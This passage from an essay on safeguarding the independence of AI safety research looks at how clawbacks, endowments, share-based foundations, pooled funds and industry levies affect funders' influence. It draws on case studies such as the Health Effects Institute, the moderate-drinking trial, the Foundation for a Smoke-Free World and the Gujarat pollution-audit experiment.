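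Some FTX grantees lost money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organisations in the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023 the estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million. Without waiting for a claim, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

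These claims, known as clawbacks, make a large donor a greater risk than its share of annual income suggests. Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year and has received 30 per cent of it from a donor that goes bankrupt. The institute loses $1.2 million a year and may also owe the donor's estate two years of past gifts, or $2.4 million, most of which it has already spent on salaries. Reserves help only if they are large enough to cover both the lost income and the repayment.

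Spreading income across donors limits the size of such a claim but doesn't remove the risk, and a grantee can hardly audit its donors. FTX's collapse also left the field more concentrated, because FTX had been the main rival to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then invited applications from grantees who had lost their FTX funding.

### The costs of many small donors

Research on nonprofits gives only modest support for diversification. In *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019), Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung combined 258 estimates from 40 studies and found a small positive association between varied income and financial health. Jiahuan Lu, Weiwei Lin and Qiushi Wang found at most a slight benefit in another meta-analysis published the same year.

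Most of this work measures the mix of income types, such as donations, government grants, fees and investments, so a charity with ten thousand donors and no other income would count as highly concentrated. The studies also measure financial outcomes, so they cannot show whether a research institute with more donors is more willing to publish results that one of them dislikes. It is reasonable to think so, because the institute would lose less if any one donor left, but the studies don't test this.

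Small grants also take up a lot of time. If each grant requires 80 hours of applications, meetings and reports, whatever its size, an institute that raises $5 million in ten grants spends 800 hours on them. Raising the same sum in a hundred grants takes 8,000 hours, the work of more than four full-time employees for a year. Donors who restrict their money to favourite projects can also pull the research in different directions. An appeal to the public avoids most of the paperwork, but it is hard to persuade people outside the field to fund technical work on model evaluations, and an institute that bans gifts from AI company employees has to check far more donors if it raises money this way.

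Large grants that run for several years reduce these costs and delay the next renewal. Coefficient has approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch can plan ahead and has less reason to worry that any one report will affect its funding. But if Coefficient declined to renew, Epoch would have to replace almost $23 million a year or shrink, and few other funders could give that much.

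For a small institute, building reserves may be a cheaper protection than finding more donors. The institute at the start of this section, which gets half of its $4 million from one foundation and has $1 million in the bank, could survive for six months without that foundation. It could extend this to a year by cutting the foundation's share to a quarter, which would mean raising $1 million from other donors every year, or by doubling its reserves, which would mean raising $1 million once.

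## Endowments and irrevocable gifts

An endowment is capital that an organisation owns and invests, spending only part of it each year. Ordinary reserves eventually run out after a donor leaves, but a large enough endowment can pay for the work indefinitely, so nobody outside the organisation decides each year whether it survives.

### How much capital it takes

An institute needs capital equal to its annual budget divided by its spending rate, the share of the fund it spends each year. A $10 million budget requires $250 million at a rate of 4 per cent, or $200 million at 5 per cent. Institutions choose rates in this range because they hope to earn about that much after inflation, which would preserve the fund's value.

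Few AI safety organisations could raise such sums. Donors committed roughly $71 million to METR over six months of 2026. If METR had put all of that into an endowment and spent 4 per cent of it a year, it would have $2.8 million to spend annually, little more than half of what it thought one of its main lines of work could use in 2026.

A market fall can also force the institute to cut its budget. If the $250 million portfolio halves, 4 per cent of what remains is $5 million, half the previous budget. If the institute keeps spending $10 million a year, and its investments return 4 per cent after inflation, the money runs out in about 18 years. Many endowments make the cut more gradual by applying the rate to the average of the last three year-end values. The budget then falls to $8.3 million, $6.7 million and finally $5 million, which gives the institute time to look for other donors.

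A cheaper choice is to spend the capital itself over a fixed period. With the same 4 per cent return, $81 million, about a third of the cost of a permanent endowment, pays for ten years at $10 million a year. This protects the institute almost as well until the last few years, when it has to start asking for money again. People who expect the decisive years of AI development to come soon will probably prefer this to locking up $250 million.

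An institute that relies on investment income may also fail the American public support test, because that income counts towards total support but not public support. It would then become a private foundation and pay a 1.39 per cent tax on that income. The tax on $10 million would be $139,000, which is little to pay for not needing donors.

### Pledges, conditions and completed gifts

Donors often announce gifts that they can still withdraw. American courts enforce some pledges (promises to give later), particularly if the charity has relied on them, but a donor can word a pledge so that it is not legally binding. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

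A charity receives or keeps a conditional grant only if it meets a stated condition, such as raising matching funds or finishing a first phase of work. The donor usually decides whether the charity has met the condition, and so keeps some power over it until then. A restricted gift belongs to the charity once paid, but the charity must use it for a stated purpose or invest it as an endowment. The donor can't demand the money back just because they dislike a report.

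A completed, irrevocable gift without restrictions protects independence best, because the donor has handed over the money and kept no right to recover it or direct its use. Even this protection isn't absolute, since FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover past gifts from grantees.

A gift can also be irrevocable without giving researchers any security. An Anthropic employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, but she still recommends which charities get the money and when. An institute that wants her support has to ask for each grant. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money may stay in the fund for years.

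### What a donor can enforce

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA), drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It replaced a 1972 model law under which a charity generally could not spend an endowment's gains once the fund had fallen below the value of the original gift. Under the Utah version, reproduced in Utah LexGraph's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2007), a charity may spend what it "determines to be prudent" for the fund's purposes and duration, subject to the donor's written intent. An institute whose $250 million gift had halved could therefore keep drawing on it. But some states presume that spending more than 7 per cent of a fund's average value in a year is imprudent, and the institute would eventually exceed that threshold if it refused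 to cut its $10 million budget.

These rules apply to endowments that a donor created in writing. If a board sets aside unrestricted money and calls it an endowment, a later board can spend it all.

The simplest way to change a restriction is to ask the donor. Michigan's law, given in CounselStack's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2009), lets a charity drop or alter a restriction if the donor agrees "in a record", which the donor may do in advance. Otherwise the charity can apply to a court. In Maryland, according to CounselStack, a court may change a restriction on managing or investing the fund when the donor is dead or unavailable and the restriction has become obsolete or impracticable. According to Greenleaf Trust (2023), Michigan courts can also change such a restriction if it has become wasteful or if circumstances have changed in ways the donor did not foresee.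 In every case the money must still go to a charitable purpose of the institution.

Suppose a donor endows work on one technique for inspecting AI models, and ten years later nobody uses that technique. The institute then needs the donor's consent to change the purpose of the gift, and the donor is free to ask for something in return. The institute can avoid this by getting consent at the start, or by persuading the donor to define the purpose as broadly as "research on the safety of AI".

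State attorneys general do most of the enforcing, and a donor usually cannot sue over a completed gift unless the gift agreement allows it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent* argues that many states protect donors' wishes too weakly and that charities increasingly disregard them. The complaint is fair when someone endows a professorship in one subject and the university spends the money on another. But a donor with strong rights to sue could also use them to threaten a safety institute over an unwelcome finding.

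### Seats on the board

Donors who can't reclaim their money can still keep influence by sitting on the board or choosing its members, because the board appoints the director, approves the budget and sets the spending rate. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety. A sponsor could use the same arrangement to protect a product.

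In 1953 the aviation magnate Howard Hughes gave his aircraft company to a new medical research institute and made himself its sole trustee. He kept control of the company, and the institute spent little on research for many years. After he died, a Delaware court appointed new trustees, who sold the company to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute then became one of the world's largest private funders of biology. The case shows that even a completed gift can give the recipient little independence while the donor runs it.

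A gift agreement can bar the donor and the donor's relatives and employees from the board, or allow them a single seat for a fixed term.

### Three endowed organisations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, became rich from an unexpectedly valuable gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent him about half of all the coins without his asking. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), Buterin had expected it to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins. It sold them for roughly $500 million and turned to political advocacy.

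At an annual spending rate of 4 per cent, $500 million supports $20 million a year indefinitely. Because the gift was unconditional, Buterin could criticise how the institute used it but could not take it back. It is hard to say how far the money changed the institute's willingness to confront AI companies, since the institute was already organising open letters about AI in 2015. Buterin might well have attached conditions if he had known how much he was giving.

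The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how data and AI affect society, is protected less directly. The Nuffield Foundation set it up in 2018 with £5 million over five years. Nuffield is funded by its own endowment, so it can keep the institute open without the approval of technology companies or anyone else. But the institute is part of the foundation and has no endowment of its own. This leaves it well protected from AI companies but much less protected from Nuffield's trustees, who could decide to spend the money on something else.

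The Scott Trust has the longest record. John Scott, whose family owned the *Manchester Guardian*, gave up his ownership in 1936 by putting the newspaper into a trust, partly so that death duties would not force a sale. The trust exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. It now has a fund of more than £1 billion, built up largely by selling other holdings, such as its stake in the car-sales company Auto Trader.

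At 4 per cent a year, the *Guardian*'s £1.25 billion fund would provide £50 million, far less than the paper costs to run. The paper earns most of its budget from readers and advertisers and uses the fund to cover losses, which in recent years have been in the tens of millions. An AI safety institute could also use an endowment to supplement its other income. If the endowment covered a fifth of its budget, the institute would still need donors but could turn one of them down. The *Guardian*'s fund has limits, however. In 2016, management announced plans to cut costs by a fifth after heavy losses had helped shrink the fund from about £840 million to about £740 million in under a year.

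Evidence that the trust makes the paper bolder is mostly anecdotal. In 2013 the *Guardian* published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, despite strong pressure from the British government. But the *Washington Post*, which then belonged to a publicly traded company, published them too.

### Endowments held in AI company shares

An endowment frees an institute from donors, but the institute still has a financial interest in whatever it invests in. If it holds all of its $250 million in one AI company's shares, it has a reason to avoid damaging reports about the company even without any threat, because a report that lowers the share price by 4 per cent would cost it $10 million, a full year's budget.

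The largest endowment of this kind belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, a total of about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

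The foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. Its giving sped up over the following year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. Even so, a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in that time. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this link as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give as OpenAI succeeds. The link also means that safety researchers with foundation grants depend on OpenAI's success for that funding.

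Under American law, a private foundation generally may not own more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares, counting those held by the foundation's insiders. The rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake was about 26 per cent, because it isn't a private foundation.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. It has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, a form it chose so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic therefore still controls the shares. When it announced the fund, it had not disclosed who would oversee it or whom it would support (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*,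 2026).

Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching gifts could add about $53 billion. Together with the fund, these came to about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95, and $144 billion two trading days later. The value of the founders' separate pledge has changed even more. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated it at nearly $80 billion using the last private share price in October. At the listing price it was worth $112 billion.

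Little of this money can reach researchers yet. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November of that year. Institutes therefore have a few months to decide what to do with gifts of shares.

Selling the shares is the obvious way to end an endowment's dependence on one company's value, and UPMIFA requires charities to diversify unless special circumstances justify keeping a concentrated holding. The Nuffield Foundation began in 1943 with shares in Lord Nuffield's car company, Morris Motors, and now holds a broad portfolio. An embedded evaluator should fix the dates of sale in advance, because it may know things about the company that other investors don't. Moving shares into a charity without selling them is less effective.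 Pollard notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If that nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic's value.

Keeping shares in AI companies could suit a fund that supports many kinds of safety work, but it doesn't suit an evaluator. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has proposed that a charity may do more good by investing in the industry it worries about, because it will have most money when that industry is growing fastest and doing most harm. An evaluator's reports, however, are worth little if readers suspect it of protecting its portfolio. That suspicion might often be unfair, since one report would rarely move the share price of a company as large as Anthropic. But an evaluator that owned the shares would also gain from looser regulation and lose from a pause in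 AI development, and both could affect its advice.

### What secure funding did for biologists

The best-known evidence on secure funding comes from the institute that Hughes founded. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Hughes institute with similar scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. The Hughes institute chooses people instead of projects and tolerates early failure. It supported the scientists in the study for renewable terms of five years, which have since been extended to seven. If it drops someone, it phases out their funding. A standard NIH grant is usually shorter, pays for a specified project and is harder to renew if early results disappoint.

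The researchers tracked the work of 73 scientists from their appointment by the institute, between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. They compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a longer NIH award for promising work. After adjusting for earlier achievements, they estimated that Hughes support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Hughes scientists also took up new topics more often, judging by the keywords on their papers, and produced more flops.

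This is good evidence that patient funding encourages people to explore, although the study wasn't randomized. The Hughes institute picks people it expects to do unusually well, and it may have spotted promise that didn't show in their records. It also gave them prestige and generous budgets, so the study can't isolate the effect of security.

The study is even weaker evidence about independence. The NIH does not sell a product that its grantees test, and citations don't measure whether a scientist would publish something her funder disliked. The scientists also didn't have endowments of their own, since they faced review every five years. A researcher who can keep her funding after a failed experiment could plausibly also keep it after an unwelcome finding, but the study did not test that.

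### Who holds an endowed institute to account

Critics of endowments object that a body with its own money answers to nobody. An institute that has to raise funds must persuade someone its work is worth paying for, while an endowed one could produce dull or mistaken research for decades. Attorneys general can act if trustees steal or misuse the money, but they don't judge the quality of research. In December 2024, *Guardian* and *Observer* journalists went on strike over the planned sale of the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s sister paper, but the Scott Trust approved the sale. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI critics, asked whether the company's foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

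The objection is reasonable, but donors are poorly placed to hold an institute accountable. They can punish it for a true but inconvenient finding as easily as for a bad one, and most of them can't tell whether a technical evaluation is sound. Outside review is a better remedy, and the Hughes institute already has outside scientists review its researchers before it renews them. An endowed AI safety institute could commission a published review every five years from experts chosen by neither its staff nor its donors, and limit how long trustees serve. The donor could also require it to spend all its capital within twenty years, so that the trustees would have to show results to new donors if they wanted the institute to continue.

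## Pooled funds between the funder and the researcher

Few institutes will ever have an endowment. A pooled fund is a cheaper way to separate researchers from funders, because no single company can choose which researcher gets a grant or punish a researcher by ending one.

### How a pooled fund works

Suppose four AI companies each pay $5 million a year into a fund for research on whether AI agents report their own failures. If the payments are voluntary, the fund has to keep the companies willing to contribute, because losing one would cut its budget by a quarter. A legal requirement to pay would let the fund displease the companies without losing their money.

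If the companies appoint the fund's board, they can pick people who share their views and so influence the fund without interfering later. The board, or a committee it appoints, chooses the projects. It is safest to let the companies comment on broad priorities but take no part in judging applications. People who did not choose a study should review its results, because those who chose it may want it to look like a success. The fund also needs a rule on when a company may stop paying. For example, a company that has paid five years in advance can't respond to an unfavorable report by withholding the next year's money.

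Pooling money from several funders reduces each one's influence only when they want different things. If four companies pay into a fund, a finding that one company's AI agent hides more failures than its rivals' agents would displease that company and probably please the other three. But evidence for stricter regulation of all such agents might displease all four, and the fund would then be little safer from their influence than an institute with one sponsor.

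### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, gets its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry, which often disagree. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), HEI's president at the time, traces the institute to a 1977 law that required vehicle makers to test the health effects of emissions. The industry and the EPA were soon producing what Greenbaum calls "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to try another approach, and HEI opened in 1980.

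As of 2000, HEI typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. If those companies paid equal shares, each supplied less than 2 per cent of the total, so HEI could easily survive losing any one of them, but losing the EPA would be much worse. Both sides still pay, and the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the EPA and 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors of its research programme. No levy forces the companies to support HEI, but their legal duty to test emissions presumably made a shared institute more attractive.

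The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, and the Review Committee examines every result. HEI publishes all results, whether or not they show harm, with the Review Committee's commentary. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome one. Every five years, HEI draws up a new research plan and the sponsors renew their funding.

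Under the Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, sponsors can comment on a draft call for proposals, but they can't apply for the money or help decide who gets it, and their employees can't sit on either committee. As exceptions, HEI may send a sponsor's employee to inspect a laboratory if that person has the most suitable expertise, and may ask people associated with sponsors to review some special reports. These exceptions are understandable in a field where industry employs many of the experts, but they give sponsors some contact with the research.

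### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's most famous project concerned two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17 per cent difference. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress questioned the methods, and some demanded the underlying data. The researchers would not release the data because they had promised confidentiality to the people they studied.

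Harvard and the Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on. Harvard and the Cancer Society gave the team access to the data without making it public. A separate panel from the Review Committee checked the team's work, and the original researchers added comments to the published report.

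Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It put the increase in the risk of death associated with pollution at 28 per cent in the Six Cities data, against the original 26 per cent, and at 18 per cent in the Cancer Society data, against 17 per cent. The team then tested whether other factors could explain the link between pollution and death. Adding variables such as physical activity and marital status made no material difference. But the link weakened substantially in the Six Cities data when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution over the period, though it remained statistically significant. It also weakened in the Cancer Society data when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

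Both sides had reasons to accept this result. Neither had chosen the analysts, and both could propose questions before anyone knew the answers. The EPA, the industry and Congress had all supported the project at the outset, which made it awkward to reject later. Industry got the outside check it had wanted on the raw data, and Harvard kept its promise to participants. HEI takes no position on policy, so nobody could point to an earlier stand it had to defend.

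The agreement covered the calculations more than the regulations based on them. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that critics attacked the Six Cities work as "secret science", and in 2018 the EPA itself proposed to limit its use of studies whose data were not public. The reanalysis suited the EPA, which paid half of HEI's budget, but the other half came from companies that had reason to fear stricter limits, and they kept paying. That is fairly good evidence that a pooled fund can survive producing findings that some of its funders dislike.

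### The trial of moderate drinking

The NIH's Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial also combined public and industry money, but it failed before producing any results. Researchers were to advise some of the 7,800 participants, all aged 50 or over, to have one drink a day and the others to abstain, and to compare rates of heart disease and diabetes over about six years. The NIH's alcohol institute planned to contribute $20 million. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018) reports private donations of $67.7 million from companies including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Diageo and Heineken.

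The companies paid a separate foundation that raises private money for the NIH, so officially they had no contact with the researchers. The director of the alcohol institute said donors had "no leverage whatsoever". But an NIH working group found that officials, researchers and companies had been in touch since 2013. Its report, which MDedge quotes, describes frequent emails before the foundation was involved and before the NIH had invited applications.

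Begley and Joseph (2018), in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*, write that in 2014 scientists told alcohol executives the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". Officials also had so many dealings with Kenneth Mukamal, who later led the trial, that the working group thought they had "effectively steered funding" to him. The trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up, so it "could show benefits while missing harms". It also left cancer out of the main outcomes. The NIH ended the trial in June 2018, after 105 people had enrolled.

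The safeguard failed at the choice of project. A pooled fund should collect the money and then hold a competition, but here officials first settled on a study and a likely leader, then persuaded companies to fund it. By the time the foundation received the money, there was little independence left for it to protect. A 2013 proposal for the trial suggested crediting the funding to NIH grants without naming the original source, which would have hidden the problem from readers.

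Oppenheimer and Bayer (2019), in *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, warn against seeing this simply as companies buying science. Officials at the alcohol institute sincerely thought that only a randomised trial could settle a long dispute, and they didn't expect to have enough public money for one. That is a fair point about their motives, but the lack of public money also put the trial's design at risk. The officials needed two-thirds of the budget from companies that could refuse, so they had to offer a trial those companies would want. *The emperor has no clothes*, a synthesis of research on the alcohol industry, concludes that asking for the money biased the trial's design.

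### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for twelve years to a new grant-making body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation claimed to be independent and said it expected other donors, but Philip Morris was still the only funder in tax returns up to 2023, according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* on Tobacco Tactics, a website where University of Bath researchers monitor the industry.

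The rule on stopping payment failed here. According to Tobacco Tactics, the agreement required Philip Morris to keep paying only if the foundation kept its stated purpose and worked exclusively towards it. That purpose was research on alternatives to cigarettes and on "tobacco harm reduction", which generally means moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products. Philip Morris sells such products. If the board had decided to study higher cigarette taxes, for example, it could have lost the rest of about $960 million. The company could therefore keep the research on topics that suited it without rejecting any grant applications.

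The board was unlikely to test this. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of press coverage of the foundation, notes that its president appointed the directors, who received $50,000 a year. In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone add that the president had privately negotiated the foundation's purpose with the company, which paid for the arrangement. They conclude that the foundation "cannot be regarded as independent", and that publishing its contracts and early correspondence would not change this.

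In 2020 the foundation amended the agreement to describe itself as "free from improper influence" instead of "free from influence". Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, treat the change as a sign that Philip Morris was exerting influence. They collected more than 700 documents and other items over four years and found that the research stayed within the field set by the agreement. They also found close matches with a list of tactics that industries have used to influence science, but this finding is weaker than the first because they had no comparison group. A charity that favoured e-cigarettes and had never taken tobacco money might match part of the list too.

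Philip Morris cut its funding for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (now Global Action to End Smoking) to $45 million in 2020. It ended the agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million, enough for $17.5 million a year until 2030. After that, the company could no longer withdraw its funding, but by then the foundation had spent six years hiring staff and choosing grantees to suit the original purpose.

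### Britain's change from voluntary to compulsory payment

British gambling companies funded research voluntarily for years before the government made them pay. Until April 2025, each licensed operator had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment, but it could decide how much. Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which asked for 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield, the stakes an operator keeps after paying winnings. The charity had to please donors who could cut their donations at will. For a time in the early 2010s, when it was called the Responsible Gambling Trust, its chairman also chaired the bookmakers' trade association.

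The levy that replaced this system takes between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of yield, depending on the type of gambling. An online casino with a yield of £1 billion could have met GambleAware's request by giving £1 million. At the top rate, it now owes £11 million and could lose its licence if it doesn't pay. The government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent, or roughly £20 million, to research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, manages the research programme and chooses projects through its own review process.

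Under the levy, a company can no longer withhold money from researchers it dislikes, and firms that pay their share no longer subsidise those that don't. The levy also gives ministers more control over the total funding and how it is divided. Ministers have interests of their own, because a policy that sharply reduced gambling would shrink both tax revenue and the research budget. It is too early to know whether researchers funded by the levy reach different conclusions from those funded by GambleAware.

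### Pooled money in AI safety

AI companies have no such obligation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and two foundations. The fund has invited proposals on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over management.

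This makes the choice of projects the AI Safety Fund's weakest step. HEI keeps its sponsors' employees off the committees that select and review studies, while the fund belongs to an association that its sponsors control. The fund also has no equivalent of the EPA, which supplies a guaranteed half of HEI's money and has a veto over its board. The fund's philanthropists may want tougher research than the companies do, but they have neither of those powers. These weaknesses don't matter much for a study of how to stop models from helping to make a biological weapon, because all the companies would like to know the answer, but they would matter for a study that compared how often the companies' agents hide failures.

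The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project looks more like HEI. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first partners. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million and the institute announced the first 60 projects. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also receive computing power.

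The institute manages the selection, with advice from outside experts. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million and said that its money would not influence the process but would fund more of the projects that had already passed review. Reviewing projects before the money arrives reverses the order of the alcohol trial and is much safer. The next round will be a harder test of the institute's independence, because OpenAI will know what the first round funded when it decides whether to give again. The institute also relies on companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, so it has reasons apart from the grants to stay on good terms with them.

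Philanthropic funds put distance between researchers and donors, most of whom are not companies. Longview Philanthropy runs an Emerging Challenges Fund, open to donors of any size, and a Frontier AI Fund for large donors. The Frontier AI Fund had raised about $13 million by late 2025 and given most of it to 18 organisations. Longview's staff choose the grants. A donor who dislikes one can only stop giving, and the grantee may never learn who that donor was. But Longview also advises wealthy people on their private giving, so it has a strong interest in keeping them happy. It also has no equivalent of HEI's separate Review Committee, though that is normal for a fund that supports whole organisations rather than single studies.

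The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $63 million in its main round this year, separates choosing grantees from paying them less than its name suggests. It asks several recommenders to estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Software then simulates each recommender giving away a budget a little at a time, always to the applicant that recommender thinks would use the next dollar best. This protects unusual research from the prejudices of a committee. If one recommender with $1 million thinks an institute's first $600,000 is the best available use of the money, and all the others think the institute is useless, it still gets a recommendation for $600,000, though it would have lost a majority vote.

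The fund gives researchers much less protection from its funders. They decide how much money each recommender can allocate, make the final grant decisions, and pay the grants themselves. Tallinn and Moskovitz supply much of the money, so their views carry great weight. The fund can also cancel the unpaid part of a grant, as it did in October. Paying each grant in full at the start would prevent this, but recipients who hope to apply again would still depend on the funders' approval.

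A levy could give AI research a larger pool that companies could not leave. A 0.1 per cent levy on a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, about five times the amount announced at the AI Safety Fund's launch. A public research agency could run the competition, as in Britain's gambling programme, and a separate committee could review the results, as at HEI. But a levy would only compel companies to pay, so researchers who wanted to study an unreleased model would still need its developer's permission unless the law also required access.

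## Letting a third party choose and pay the evaluator

A levy like the one on British gambling companies pays for research in general. An evaluation concerns one company's product, and that company usually chooses the evaluator. A third party could choose and pay the evaluator instead.

### How hiring rewards leniency

Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator $500,000 for a yearly review. The evaluator thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting next year's contract after a mild report and a 50 per cent chance after a harsh one. A harsh report therefore costs it an expected $200,000 next year. Some evaluators will accept the loss, but the company will give more and more of its work to those who don't.

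*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies ended up giving top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages.

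### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Most plants in the study's category hired a private firm, which visited three times, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it checked little of their work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were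 probably skipping measurements.

The sample consisted of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.
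- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" happened but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

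Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

False reporting was routine under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors tended to choose figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5 per cent.

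Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

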